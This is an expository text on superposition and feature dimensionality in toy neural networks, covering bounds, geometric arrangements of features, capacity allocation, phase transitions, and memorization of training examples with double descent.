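σ_i ≤ ( (λ_max − λ_min) / (λ_max + λ_min) )².

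For eigenvalues between 1.9 and 2.1, this is at most 0.0025. Feature vectors in a trained network are almost never exact eigenvectors, but they can be fairly far from meeting the condition without changing the total much.

In a narrow layer, a total close to the width is only weak evidence of an orderly arrangement, because 1,024 unit vectors in random directions would give nearly the same total. The squared dot product of two such vectors is 1/m on average, where m is the width, so the denominator of each dimensionality is about 1 + 1023/m. Without any training, the dimensionalities would add up to about 15.8 at a width of 16, or 98.5 percent of the width, but only about 342 at a width of 512, or 67 percent. The evidence that training organizes the features therefore comes mainly from the wider networks.

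Ivanov and colleagues also tested the structure more directly on all 3,276,800 feature vectors from these runs. For each cluster of features, they measured how much of each vector's squared length lay in a single eigenspace, the set of directions that share one eigenvalue. They also checked whether D_f was proportional to ‖w_i‖² with slope 1/λ, as it is in a tight frame. The fit depended strongly on sparsity. Dense features formed tighter arrangements, which Ivanov and colleagues attribute to stronger interference between the features, while very sparse features were more spread out across the eigenvalues.

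A total near the width limits how much leverage the spread-out features can hold. If the total is 98 percent of the width and the rank is full, features with a slack of at least 0.2 can hold at most a tenth of the total leverage, because otherwise their slack alone would exceed the missing 2 percent. There could still be many such features if each has a small leverage score. Ivanov and colleagues' account of the geometry depends on the total being near the width, which they verified only in toy models.

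### What the bound implies for the average feature

Dividing the bound by the number of features gives

mean D_f ≤ m/n.

In the 3,200 runs, the mean dimensionality could be at most about 0.016 (16/1,024) in the narrowest networks and 0.5 in the widest. For a layer of width 4,096 that represents a million features, the limit would be about 0.004. We therefore can't conclude much from a low mean until we compare it with m/n.

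The bound also means that at most m/t features can have a dimensionality of t or more, since otherwise their dimensionalities alone would add up to more than the width m. In the layer of width 4,096, at most 8,192 of the million features can have a dimensionality of 1/2 or more.

For unit vectors, we can turn this into a limit on how close to perpendicular they can all be. If the mean dimensionality is at most m/n, the mean of the denominators is at least n/m, because the average of the reciprocals of positive numbers is never less than the reciprocal of their average. After subtracting the 1 that each feature contributes to its own denominator, at least n/m − 1 is left, on average, for the squared dot products with the n − 1 other features. So at least one pair of vectors must have a dot product whose size is no less than

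√( (n − m) / (m(n − 1)) ).

Ivanitskiy and colleagues give this as the Welch–Rankin bound. Only tight frames in which all pairs overlap equally, such as the triangle, can reach it. For 1,024 unit vectors, the largest overlap must be at least 0.25 at a width of 16 and at least 0.03 at a width of 512.

This bound does not limit how many features a nonlinear decoder can recover. Shi and colleagues measure that separately with the packing degree, which is the number of features per dimension that a given kind of decoder can recover to within a stated error. An antipodal pair of very sparse features has a packing degree of 2 with a ReLU decoder, even though the two features' dimensionalities add up to 1.

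## What feature dimensionality shows in trained toy models

The bound on the total does not determine how a trained network divides its dimensions among its features. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which all features are equally important and equally sparse. They trained ReLU output models of width 30 on 400 independent features and varied the sparsity from model to model.

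### Plateaus at 1 and 1/2

They started with a single number for the whole layer, the dimensions per feature:

m / Σ_i ‖w_i‖².

Represented features have squared lengths of about 1 and dropped ones about 0, so the sum of squared lengths is roughly the number of represented features. The ratio of dimensions to this sum was 1 for dense features and fell unevenly as they became sparser, with plateaus at 1 and 1/2. It stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities. In that range, the features formed antipodal pairs, with two features to each dimension.

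The layer-wide ratio's plateau at 1 can occur without 30 features having a dimension each. When all 400 features are dense, independent and equally variable, storing 30 perpendicular mixtures of them works as well as storing 30 individual features. With the mixtures, the rows of W are perpendicular and have length 1, so the squared lengths of the 400 columns add up to 30 and the ratio is 1. But the frame operator is the identity, so each D_f equals the feature's squared length, which averages only 30/400 = 0.075. This is why a plot of the individual dimensionalities shows no cluster at 1.

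The network's size made little difference. Elhage and colleagues report that the number of features did not matter as long as it was much larger than the width, and that doubling the width just doubled the number of features the network represented.

### Shapes behind the fractions

The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at 3/4 (tetrahedron), 2/3 (triangle), 1/2 (antipodal pair), 2/5 (pentagon) and 3/8 (square antiprism), with dropped features at 0. Each fraction is the number of dimensions the shape in parentheses spans, divided by its number of corners.

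Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which is to find how electric charges arrange themselves on a sphere when they repel one another. If all represented features have vectors of length 1 and the biases are zero, training can reduce the loss only by reducing interference, which depends on the angles between the vectors. Training then amounts to spreading points over a sphere, as in the Thomson problem, but with an unusual rule for how strongly they repel.

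For five charges, the solution to the Thomson problem is a triangular bipyramid, with three charges around the equator and one at each pole. Five features in three dimensions would each get 3/5 of a dimension if they shared equally, but the plot has no cluster at 3/5 because the bipyramid divides the dimensions unequally. The three features on the equator form a triangle in a plane and get 2/3 each, while the two at the poles share the perpendicular dimension and get 1/2 each, so 3/5 is only the average.

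A pentagonal bipyramid also has features of unequal dimensionality. Its seven features average 3/7, but five have a dimensionality of 2/5 and two have 1/2. An octahedron consists of three antipodal pairs on perpendicular axes, so all six of its features have a dimensionality of 1/2.

Shapes from three-dimensional space may turn up in a layer with 30 dimensions because the layer can divide into many small perpendicular subspaces, each with its own shape. Elhage and colleagues suspected that training favors such divisions because they limit how many features can interfere at once. They also warned that the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might partly be a quirk of their model. Shi and colleagues later pointed out that other training objectives and correlated data lead to different arrangements, which supports the warning. A shape therefore needs to be interpreted together with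 the network and data that produced it.

### When sharing a dimension pays

We can work out by hand when an antipodal pair is worthwhile. Take a ReLU output model with one hidden dimension and two equally important features, each active with probability p = 1 − S. If the network keeps one feature and drops the other, the best it can do for the dropped feature is to output its average value. The loss is then the variance of that feature:

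p/3 − p²/4.

If the network instead gives the features the vectors 1 and −1, with zero biases, it makes errors only when both are active. Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two strengths. The square of the smaller strength averages 1/6, and there are two outputs, so the loss is

p²/3.

The pair's loss is lower than the loss from dropping a feature when p is below 4/7, that is, when each feature is zero more than about 43 percent of the time. At p = 0.1, the pair's loss is about a ninth as large.

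Elhage and colleagues tested this small case with features of unequal importance, training ten networks for each combination of importance and sparsity. The second feature was either left out, represented in the same dimension as the first, or represented there alone, with sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. Comparing the losses of the three arrangements predicted the same pattern, with the best arrangement changing abruptly where two of the loss curves cross.

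### Capacity as a budget

Comparing every arrangement becomes impractical with more features and dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues instead treat the layer's total capacity, or dimensionality, as a fixed amount to divide among the features, all of which the best network uses.

The marginal benefit of a feature is how much the loss falls per unit of extra capacity for that feature. If two features each have part of a dimension and one has the higher marginal benefit, moving a little capacity to it lowers the loss. At the optimum, therefore, all features with capacities between 0 and 1 have the same marginal benefit. A feature gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below this shared value even at zero capacity. It gets a full dimension, the most any feature can use, if its marginal benefit is still above that value at a capacity of 1.

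Whether features share dimensions depends on how the marginal benefit of capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. If the marginal benefit falls, several features can each have a fractional capacity, with equal marginal benefits. If it rises, moving capacity from one partly represented feature to another always helps, until every feature has a capacity of either 0 or 1.

Bal trained a network with 32 features and a width of 8, so it had too few dimensions to give each feature its own. Each feature was zero 95 percent of the time, and each was 10 percent less important than the one before. The network almost completely dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22 well.

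### The quadratic model

Scherlis and colleagues solved the allocation exactly for their quadratic model. Its target is a single number,

y = Σ_i v_i x_i²,

where v_i is the importance of feature i. The network's output is the sum of its squared hidden activations plus a bias. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their kurtosis, κ, is the average of x_i⁴. It is high if a feature is usually zero and occasionally large, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution.

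With the best bias, the expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σ_i (‖w_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)².

The left-hand sum is the loss from giving the squared features the wrong coefficients. The right-hand sum is the loss from interference, which makes the output depend on products of different features. Higher kurtosis increases the loss from a given error in the coefficients but doesn't change the loss from the same amount of interference, so the trained network has more interference.

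In terms of D_f, the interference term is 2 Σ_i ‖w_i‖⁴ (1/D_f − 1). Differentiating the loss with respect to D_f gives a marginal benefit of 2(‖w_i‖²/D_f)². For a given D_f, the squared length with the lowest loss is

‖w_i‖² = (κ − 1) v_i / (κ − 3 + 2/D_f).

Substituting this into the marginal benefit gives

2 [ (κ − 1) v_i / ((κ − 3) D_f + 2) ]².

The share D_f appears only once, multiplied by κ − 3. If κ is above 3, the marginal benefit falls as the share grows, so sharing can pay. If κ is below 3, it rises, and the m most important features take a full dimension each. For a feature that is zero with probability S and otherwise spread evenly over an interval centered on zero, the kurtosis is

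κ = 9 / (5(1 − S)),

which is above 3 when S is above 0.4. This is close to the 43 percent found for the antipodal pair, although the two networks perform different tasks.

Setting the marginal benefit equal to a common price of 2λ² gives the solution for κ above 3:

D_f = ( (κ − 1) v_i/λ − 2 ) / (κ − 3).

The share is 0 if the formula gives a negative number and 1 if it gives a number above 1. The value of λ makes the shares add up to the width. For features that share dimensions, λ equals ‖w_i‖²/D_f, so it is also the eigenvalue of the frame operator in their subspace.

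In one example, a network has six features and three dimensions, and five of the features have importance 1. The table shows the importance below which the network drops the sixth feature and the importance above which it gives that feature a full dimension.

| Probability that a feature is active | Kurtosis | Dropped below | Full dimension above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
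| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.02 | 2.46 |

When features are active 60 percent of the time, the sixth feature jumps from no dimension to a full one as its importance passes 1. When they are active 10 percent of the time, its share of a dimension grows gradually over a twelvefold range of importance and is 1/2 when all six features are equally important.

Scherlis and colleagues also trained the ReLU output model for comparison. Its sparse features shared dimensions too, but their shares changed less smoothly than in the quadratic model. Over a large range of settings, the varied feature's share stayed close to 1/2, which suggests it was in an antipodal pair. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could remain in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other, which never happened in the quadratic model. The budget argument therefore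 explains why some features get nothing and others get a whole dimension, but its smooth formula for the shares in between applies only to the quadratic model.

### Features that differ in frequency

Features in real data vary in frequency. Elhage and colleagues studied the effect of this with five equally important features in two dimensions, each initially active in 5 percent of inputs, by varying the frequency of one of them. When the frequencies are equal, the feature vectors form a regular pentagon, and each feature has a dimensionality of 2/5. If one feature becomes more frequent, the other vectors move away from it, leaving it more room, and if it becomes rarer, they move closer.

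The pentagon deforms smoothly until one feature is about 2.5 times rarer than the others. The loss curves of two arrangements cross at this point, as they do for two features in one dimension. Beyond it, the best arrangement is two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature dropped. Four features now have dimensionality 1/2 and the dropped one has 0, so the total is still 2.

A trained network does not always find the better arrangement, because gradient descent has difficulty moving from one arrangement to another. Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss. In a single run near the crossing, a rare feature could therefore have close to 2/5 of a dimension or none, depending on where training started.

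The harm associated with a given D_f depends on how often the overlapping features occur together. In another experiment, a network of width 10 had two sets of ten features, and the features in each set were always active or inactive together. The network made the vectors within each set nearly perpendicular, so the overlaps were mainly between vectors from different sets. If the vectors within each set were exactly perpendicular and all had length 1, every feature would have a dimensionality of 1/2, but an input that activated only one set would cause no interference among the active features.

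### Jumps during training

Elhage and colleagues also tracked each feature's dimensionality while training one network whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs, where each feature has dimensionality 1/2. The values reached 1/2 in jumps rather than smoothly, and some features swapped values. The loss fell suddenly at the same time as the jumps, slightly at the first and more at the second. They suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger networks are made up of many such jumps, each too small to see.

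In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) derived a closed formula for the loss and showed that, with two hidden dimensions, regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. In their experiments, these polygons also shaped training, which moved from simple arrangements with high loss to more complex ones with low loss. This fits the idea that arrangements change suddenly from one shape to another, but the results cover only layers with two dimensions.

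Large networks may learn differently. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) compared networks with and without superposition on 1,024 features of decreasing importance. The network with superposition learned all of them in parallel, while the one without it learned only about the first 400, one at a time in order of importance. Many features improving together would produce a smooth loss curve without hidden jumps, so the 2022 explanation of smooth curves remains a conjecture.

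### A 2026 replication, and a false case of superposition

Bal's July 2026 experiments repeated the sparsity study at a width of 20, with 20, 40, 80 and 160 features and seven sparsity levels.

The networks with 20 features served as a control because they had a dimension for every feature, so features did not have to share dimensions. Yet after the first round of training, which lasted 1,500 steps, about 8 percent of the features counted as superposed at a sparsity of 0.95, and about 82 percent at 0.99. When Bal retrained the networks with suspicious results for 8,000 steps, the superposition disappeared and the loss fell to almost zero.

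At a sparsity of 0.99, each feature is active in one input in a hundred, so training rarely adjusts its vector. After 1,500 steps, the vectors had not yet moved apart. A low D_f can therefore mean that training stopped too early. This risk is greatest for sparse features, which are also the ones we expect to find in superposition. Training a network with as many dimensions as features is a way to check for this that takes little compute.

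The results for 40 or more features should be interpreted with more care because Bal appears to have calculated the scores without scaling each feature's vector to unit length. If so, a score above 0.9, which Bal counted as a dedicated dimension, only means that the squared projections of all the feature vectors onto that feature's direction add up to less than about 1.11.

| Sparsity | 40 features | 80 features | 160 features |
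|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 2% | 51% | 47% |
| 0.8 and above | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table gives the average percentage of features that scored above 0.9. Used as a measure of crowding, these percentages agree with the 2022 results. Dense features give about one unit of squared length per dimension, which is the plateau at 1, and the directions become more crowded as the features become sparser. With 40 features, the crowding had already begun at a sparsity of 0.3, while with 80 or 160 it began between 0.3 and 0.6.

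### From partial to full representation

The networks in this section are all small. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the ReLU output model on 10,000 equally important features and varied its width. They describe sparsity by Ē, the average number of features active in an input, which is n(1 − S) when features are equally sparse. In their main experiment Ē was 50, so each feature was active in 0.5% of inputs.

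In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with vector lengths of order 1 and the other with lengths close to 0, although nothing in the data distinguished the features. Guo and colleagues call this partial representation. As the width grew, more features joined the first group, until all of them had vectors of nearly the same length, which the paper calls full representation.

To count the represented features, they used the lengths of the vectors:

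r = (Σ_i ‖w_i‖²)² / Σ_i ‖w_i‖⁴.

This is the participation ratio again, with squared lengths in place of variances. If k vectors have the same length and the others are zero, r is k, whatever that length is. The sum of squared lengths that Elhage and colleagues used is correct only if the represented vectors have length 1. In Bal's network with 160 features at a sparsity of 0.99, the mean squared length was 1.40, so that sum would give 224 features. If the lengths were equal, r would give 160. Both measures ignore the angles between vectors, so two features with identical vectors still count as two.

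The fraction r/n rose continuously with the width and reached 1 at a critical width. The networks were in superposition on both sides of this point, since r was always larger than m. The loss fell slowly with width below the critical width and roughly in proportion to 1/m above it.

Guo and colleagues explain the transition as a balance between two costs. Dropping a feature costs about as much as the feature varies, and this does not depend on the width. Keeping a feature adds interference, which grows with the number of features active at once but shrinks with the width, because vectors in a wider layer overlap less. They estimated the interference by treating it as random noise with a normal distribution and assuming that the vectors form a nearly tight frame. The critical width is then of order

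Ē log(n/Ē).

For strengths spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, as in Guo and colleagues' main experiment, the constant in front is 1 when the logarithm is natural. With Ē = 50 and n = 10,000, this gives a width of about 265. They place their trained networks in the full-representation phase from a width of 350, so the formula only approximates the threshold. The critical width did grow with Ē as predicted. In compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, the same expression gives the number of random measurements needed to recover a list of n numbers of which Ē are nonzero.

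Below the critical width, the same approximation gives the number of represented features. With p = Ē/n, the probability that a feature is active, it is

r ≈ m / (p ln(1/p)).

r does not depend on the total number of features, n, and is proportional to the width. Elhage and colleagues observed this proportionality with 400 features, which suggests that their networks were mostly in the partial phase. Above the critical width, every feature already has a vector, so widening the layer cannot increase the number of features represented.

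### How far the tidy shapes extend

At a width of 350, the 10,000 features can have an average dimensionality of at most 0.035. The smallest dimensionality tied to a shape in 2022 was 3/8, more than ten times as large. When feature vectors have equal lengths, no other feature can add more to a feature's denominator than the feature itself does, so a feature with a dimensionality of 0.035 must overlap with at least 28 others. The typical feature here therefore can't belong to a pair, triangle or pentagon.

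Guo and colleagues looked at the overlaps between vectors in networks where they forced all the vectors to have equal lengths. These networks behaved almost exactly like the unconstrained networks in the full phase. The average squared overlap reached its theoretical minimum, so the vectors were close to a tight frame. At a width of 350, this minimum corresponds to a typical dot product of about 0.05 between two vectors of length 1. When the width was small compared with the number of features, the interference was also nearly normally distributed, as we would expect from many slight overlaps.

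This evidence suggests that the tight frame also appears in large networks, but the small shapes do not. Guo and colleagues associate the shapes with networks with only a few dimensions and a few active features. Results from the 3,200 networks that Ivanov and colleagues trained on 1,024 features are consistent with this, since the clearest groups came from dense features.

The transition may also explain Bal's "diffuse sharing". With 160 features at a sparsity of 0.99, Ē is 1.6 and the formula gives a critical width of about 7, well below the actual width of 20. This estimate is rough because the theory assumes that many features are active at once. But the network did keep all 160 features, with nearly equal shares, as predicted for full representation.

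When all features are alike, D_f is not very informative in this phase, because every value is close to m/n. The values differ again when some features are more frequent than others. Guo and colleagues found that the network then represents the most frequent features first and needs a larger width to represent them all. According to their calculations, frequent features also have less crowded directions, as in the stretched pentagon, but slightly shorter vectors than rare features. The vector lengths in their trained networks followed the same trend. So among the features that a large network represents, one with a longer vector can have a more crowded direction.

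## The dimensionality of a training example

Elhage and colleagues trained their toy networks on endless new random inputs, so the networks had nothing to memorize. Real training sets are finite, and large networks memorize parts of them; some language models can recite long passages word for word. In January 2023, Henighan and colleagues trained the ReLU output model on small fixed sets of examples to see how it stores what it memorizes.

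Superposition looks like a better fit for memorized passages than reserving one neuron for each, which is possible in principle but would use up neurons very quickly. An input matches at most one memorized passage, so no two of the passages' vectors are ever active together, and they can overlap.

### From feature vectors to hidden vectors

The formula for D_f only needs a list of vectors, and they don't have to be feature vectors. Henighan and colleagues used the hidden vectors of the training examples instead. If X_i is training example i, its hidden vector is h_i = WX_i, and its dimensionality is

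D_X = ‖h_i‖² / Σ_j (ĥ_i · h_j)²,

where ĥ_i is the vector of length 1 that points the same way as h_i, and j runs over all T training examples, including i. D_X is the fraction of the squared length along example i's direction that comes from example i itself. Like D_f, it lies between 0 and 1 and does not change if we rotate the hidden space or multiply all the hidden vectors by the same number.

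To compare the two measures, we can write the training examples as the columns of a matrix X with n rows and T columns. The hidden vectors are then the columns of WX, and

D_f = ‖w_i‖² / (ŵ_iᵀ WWᵀ ŵ_i),

D_X = ‖h_i‖² / (ĥ_iᵀ WXXᵀWᵀ ĥ_i).

The denominators differ only in the matrix XXᵀ, which appears between the weights in D_X. Its diagonal entries are the sums of each feature's squared values over the training set, and its other entries measure how strongly pairs of features occur together. D_f depends only on the weights, so a feature that never occurs in the training set adds as much to the denominator of D_f as a common feature with the same vector. But a feature affects that of D_X only through the examples that contain it.

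The measures coincide if the training set has one example per feature, with that feature at strength 1 and all others at zero. X is then the identity matrix, and each hidden vector is a feature vector.

### The experiment

Henighan and colleagues used 10,000 equally important features with a sparsity of 0.999, so each example has ten active features on average. They rescaled every example to length 1. Most of their networks had a width of 2, which makes it possible to plot all the vectors.

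Henighan and colleagues trained each network for 50,000 updates, each using the whole training set, with a weight decay of 0.01 (a steady pull of the weights toward zero). The learning rate rose for the first 2,500 updates and then gradually fell to zero. These choices seemed to matter, especially in narrow networks, and in some experiments they trained several networks from different random starts and kept the one with the lowest training loss. They also chose the task to show the effect in its most extreme form, so the results show that the effect is possible but not that it is typical.

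The high sparsity makes the examples nearly perpendicular. Two examples share 0.01 active features on average, so about 99 percent of pairs share none and have a dot product of exactly zero. The rescaling gives all examples the same length. Without it, the squared lengths would average 3.3 with a standard deviation of 1.4. Henighan and colleagues point out that examples with very many active features would have similar lengths without rescaling, but that keeping such examples highly sparse would require impractically many input features.

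### Why these examples are easy to memorize

According to Henighan and colleagues, the ReLU output model can memorize any number of perpendicular examples of length 1 in two dimensions, given unlimited numerical precision. We can construct such a solution by hand.

Feature strengths are never negative, so two examples are perpendicular only if they have no active feature in common. Each feature k that occurs at all therefore belongs to a single example j, where it has some strength X_kj. Choose any hidden vector h_j for each example, and set the feature vectors to

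w_k = X_kj h_j.

The squared strengths in an example add up to 1, so the network does map example j to h_j. If the input is example i, the output for feature k is

x′_k = ReLU( X_kj (h_j · h_i) + b_k ).

With the bias b_k = −c X_kj, this becomes X_kj ReLU(h_j · h_i − c). The network reproduces every example exactly if h_j · h_i − c is 1 when i = j and at most 0 otherwise.

Now place the hidden vectors at equal angles on a circle of radius r. The dot product is r² for an example with itself and at most r² cos(2π/T) with any other. Setting c to this second value, and choosing r so that

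r² (1 − cos(2π/T)) = 1,

meets both conditions for any T. (Features that never occur can have zero vectors and zero biases.)

The radius has to grow with the number of examples, from 1.2 for 5 examples to 6.8 for 30 and about 225 for 1,000. With 1,000 examples, r² is about 50,661 and c is about 50,660. The network has to subtract these two large, nearly equal numbers, so its numerical precision limits how many examples it can handle.

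The examples' equal lengths matter because the same matrix W encodes the examples as hidden vectors and decodes them. For an example of length ℓ, h_j · h_j would need to exceed the dot product of h_j with any other hidden vector by ℓ² instead of 1. Longer examples would need longer hidden vectors or wider gaps between neighboring vectors, so the polygon would no longer be regular. Henighan and colleagues note that using separate weights for encoding and decoding would remove the need for equal lengths, although the hidden vectors would still generally differ in length.

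Two other experiments support the importance of perpendicular inputs. Hobbhahn (2023), in *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent*, trained the ReLU output model on inputs with a single active feature and found that it could store a practically unlimited number of them when all were equally important. Roe and Goldstein (2025), in *Alternative Models of Superposition*, used a network without a ReLU and a loss that scored only one target feature per input. With two hidden dimensions and one active feature at a time, the target feature easily had the largest output for more than 50 of 100 features. In a run with weak background features, which make the inputs overlap, this was true for 31 features.

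### Polygons of examples

When Henighan and colleagues trained networks on small datasets, the T hidden vectors did form a regular polygon with T corners, which they call a T-gon. The feature vectors looked disordered when plotted. Each example had a dimensionality of 2/T, while the feature dimensionalities were small.

The construction above shows why the features look so different. In a regular polygon with three or more corners, WWᵀ and WXXᵀWᵀ are the same matrix, Tr²/2 times the identity. The denominators are therefore equal, and only the numerators differ. A feature with strength X_kj in example j has

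D_f = X_kj² · 2/T,

so the active features of an example divide its dimensionality among themselves. With five examples, each example has a dimensionality of 0.4 and its features have about 0.04 each. Both sets of dimensionalities add up to 2, the width of the layer, but the features' total is spread over about ten times as many vectors.

The vectors of one example's features all point the same way but have different lengths, so they don't form a polygon. Most features also never occur in a small training set. Five examples contain only about 50 of the 10,000 features, and organizing the rest would do little to reduce the training loss. In a related network with separate input and output weights, Hobbhahn found a rectangle of feature vectors around the origin. These vectors still had their random starting values because their features had never occurred.

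Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the results for width 2, and Henighan and colleagues published his replication alongside their original results. Hobbhahn obtained similar plots with 1,000 features and a sparsity of 0.99, which also gives ten active features per example.

Henighan and colleagues occasionally found the hidden vectors on two circles of different radii instead of a single polygon, apparently because training had failed to merge the circles. Neighboring vectors on different circles were separated by wide angles. These gaps are necessary because an example on the inner circle must have a larger dot product with itself than with its neighbor on the outer circle. If the outer radius is twice the inner one, the angle between the two vectors must be more than 60 degrees.

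Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) had more trouble getting networks of width 2 to memorize in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*. They used 1,000 features, a sparsity of 0.99 and only 3,000 updates. The training loss was 0 for 3 examples and 0.04 for 5, but 0.69 for 30. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of about 1 on their scale, so most of the content of those 30 examples was lost. Possible reasons are the shorter training and the greater overlap between examples, which shared about 0.1 features per pair instead of 0.01.

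### Datapoint features

Henighan and colleagues describe the corners of the polygon as "single data point features", or datapoint features. Each is active on only one of the T training examples, unlike an ordinary, generalizing feature, which is active on many inputs. A datapoint feature is therefore as sparse within the training set as a feature can be while still being active at all.

"Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent" proposes that a network overfits when it stores examples rather than features in superposition. The paper describes this theory as naive and probably too simple. If correct, the theory would make memorization understandable, because a memorizing network can look disordered when we plot its features but orderly when we plot its examples.

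Given only the training data, a datapoint feature is reasonable for a network to learn. If no two examples share an active feature, the training set can be described equally well as many features that combine at random or as T fixed patterns that never combine. The second description is simpler when T is small. Learning these patterns counts as memorization only because we know how the data were made and that new inputs will contain new combinations.

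Later work supports the idea that networks can store whole examples, but not that they need superposition to do it. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a small network with one hidden ReLU layer that removes noise from its inputs. They proved that if the network has at least as many hidden units as training examples, and every pair of examples has a negative dot product, the loss has a local minimum where each example has its own unit, whose weights are a scaled copy of that example. When they trained such a network on five photographs of faces, the faces appeared in its weights.

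In that solution, a noise-free training example activates only its own unit, so the hidden vectors are perpendicular and every example has a D_X of 1. The networks of width 2 also store examples, but the hidden vectors have to overlap because there are more examples than dimensions. The D_X of a memorized example therefore depends on how many dimensions the layer has relative to the number of examples it stores.

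### Reading a value of D_X

Five examples that form a regular pentagon of any radius each have a D_X of 2/5, just like five features in a pentagon. If 5,000 examples fall on the same five corners, 1,000 on each, the plot looks the same, but the denominators are 1,000 times as large, so each example has a D_X of only 0.0004. Henighan and colleagues found roughly this arrangement with large datasets, where the corners belonged to five generalizing features.

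Exact duplicates have the same effect on a single example. If an example has dimensionality D and we include it k times without changing any hidden vectors, each copy has

D / (1 + (k − 1)D).

| Copies | D = 1 (own direction) | D = 0.4 (pentagon) | D = 0.02 (100-gon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.0196 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.154 | 0.0185 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.087 | 0.0169 |

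If the training set contains k copies of an example that has its own direction, the example's dimensionality is divided by k. In a crowded layer, the copies change the dimensionality little because the other examples already account for most of the denominator.

Repeating a training example lowers the D_X of each copy, which is a problem for anyone using D_X to find memorized examples. An example that occurs ten times also counts ten times in the training loss, so training favors storing it more strongly. Summing D_X over the copies avoids the problem. For k copies, the sum equals the D_X of a single example whose hidden vector is √k times as long, and it increases with k unless it is already 1.

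The size of the training set also limits D_X. The bound on the sum of the dimensionalities holds for any matrix without zero columns, as Shi and colleagues state it, so we can apply it to WX. The total is at most the rank of WX, which cannot exceed the width m, and therefore

mean D_X ≤ m/T.

In a layer of width 2 with 100 examples, the mean D_X can be at most 0.02. In a layer of width 512 with 50,000 examples, the limit is about 0.01, so an example with a D_X of 0.1 is at least about ten times the mean. At most 5,120 of the 50,000 examples could have a value that high. Reporting D_X together with the limit, m/T, or as a multiple of it, therefore makes sense.

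However, a mean close to m/T is not a sign of memorization. Random directions also come close to this limit in a narrow layer, as they do for feature vectors. Thirty random hidden vectors of equal length in a plane would reach about 98 percent of it on average. The two pentagons above both reach the limit exactly, although one stores five examples and the other five features. To tell the two networks apart, we also need the feature dimensionalities, which are small in the first network and large for five features in the second.

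## How both measures change as the training set grows

Henighan and colleagues trained networks of width 2 on training sets of different sizes to see how a network moves from storing examples to storing features. For each network, they computed the dimensionality of every feature and every example. The inputs again had 10,000 sparse features, about ten of which were active in each example.

The examples formed regular polygons, with D_X equal to m/T, until the training set reached about 700 examples. Beyond that, over a range of sizes, neither the examples nor the features formed a clear pattern. From about 5,000 examples, five features had large dimensionalities and their vectors formed a pentagon. The other features and the examples had small dimensionalities.

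### Five long feature vectors and 9,995 short ones

In a perfect pentagon each feature has a dimensionality of 2/5, but the five features had noticeably lower values. Henighan and colleagues attribute the gap to the other 9,995 features. These features have short vectors, but their squared projections add up in the denominator of D_f.

Suppose the pentagon vectors have length L, and the squared lengths of all the other vectors add up to Q, spread equally over the two dimensions. Then

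D_f = L² / (5L²/2 + Q/2) = 2 / (5 + Q/L²).

If each short vector is 1 percent as long as a pentagon vector, Q/L² is 9,995 × 0.0001, or about 1, and D_f is 1/3. At 2 percent, D_f is 0.22 and the short vectors account for 44 percent of the layer's total dimensionality, although they would be hard to see in a plot.

The hidden vectors in these networks also formed a pentagon. An example with exactly one of the five features lies roughly along that feature's vector, and the rare examples with two or more lie elsewhere. But each feature is active in only one example in a thousand, so about 99.5 percent of examples contain none of the five. Their hidden vectors are sums of short vectors and lie near the center.

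### Which changes are informative

D_X falls throughout the sweep, mostly because its mean cannot exceed m/T. This bound makes a plot of D_X against T slope downward whether or not the network memorizes.

Multiplying D_X by T/m removes this trend. The result is 1 for every example in a regular polygon, so a spread of values around 1 shows that the network no longer treats all examples alike. But a high value does not always mean memorization. Suppose a network trained on 5,000 examples stores just five features. Only the examples that contain one of these features, about 25 of them, have nonzero hidden vectors. These 25 share at most two dimensions, or 0.08 each on average, which is 200 times m/T.

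The clearest sign of the transition is the jump in the largest D_f. When the examples form a polygon, no feature can have a dimensionality above 2/T, which is less than 0.003 at 700 examples. Once the pentagon forms, the largest values are about a hundred times as high.

The hidden vectors and feature vectors were longest at around 30 training examples, became much shorter in the disordered middle range, and leveled off with large training sets. The overall sizes of the weights and biases followed the same trend.

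The earlier polygon solution explains the rise in vector length, because its radius has to grow with the number of examples. But in the trained networks, the vectors stopped getting longer at around 30 examples. So with several hundred examples, the networks could not have reproduced each one exactly, even though D_X still followed m/T.

The same solution predicts how the biases compare with the weights. The length of the bias vector, divided by the square root of the sum of all squared weights, is r cos(2π/T), where r is the radius. This ratio is 0.4 for 5 examples, passes 1 at 7 examples and reaches 6.6 at 30. When Adam Jermyn repeated the sweep, the biases were smaller than the weights for the smallest training sets and larger for somewhat bigger ones, as predicted. They were smaller than the weights again once the networks had learned generalizing features.

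### Double descent

As the training set grows, test loss (the average error on new inputs) sometimes falls, rises and then falls again, instead of falling steadily as we would expect. This pattern, called double descent, can also appear as a network gets larger or trains for longer.

For each training set size, Henighan and colleagues trained four networks on different random training sets and averaged their test losses. The average had a clear but low bump, peaking at about 1.01, between the sizes at which the networks stored examples and those at which they stored features. Every input has length 1, so a network that always outputs zero has a loss of exactly 1, and at the peak the trained networks did slightly worse than that. Even after the transition, a network this narrow can get the loss only slightly below 1, because five features carry on average only 5/10,000 of an input's squared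 length.

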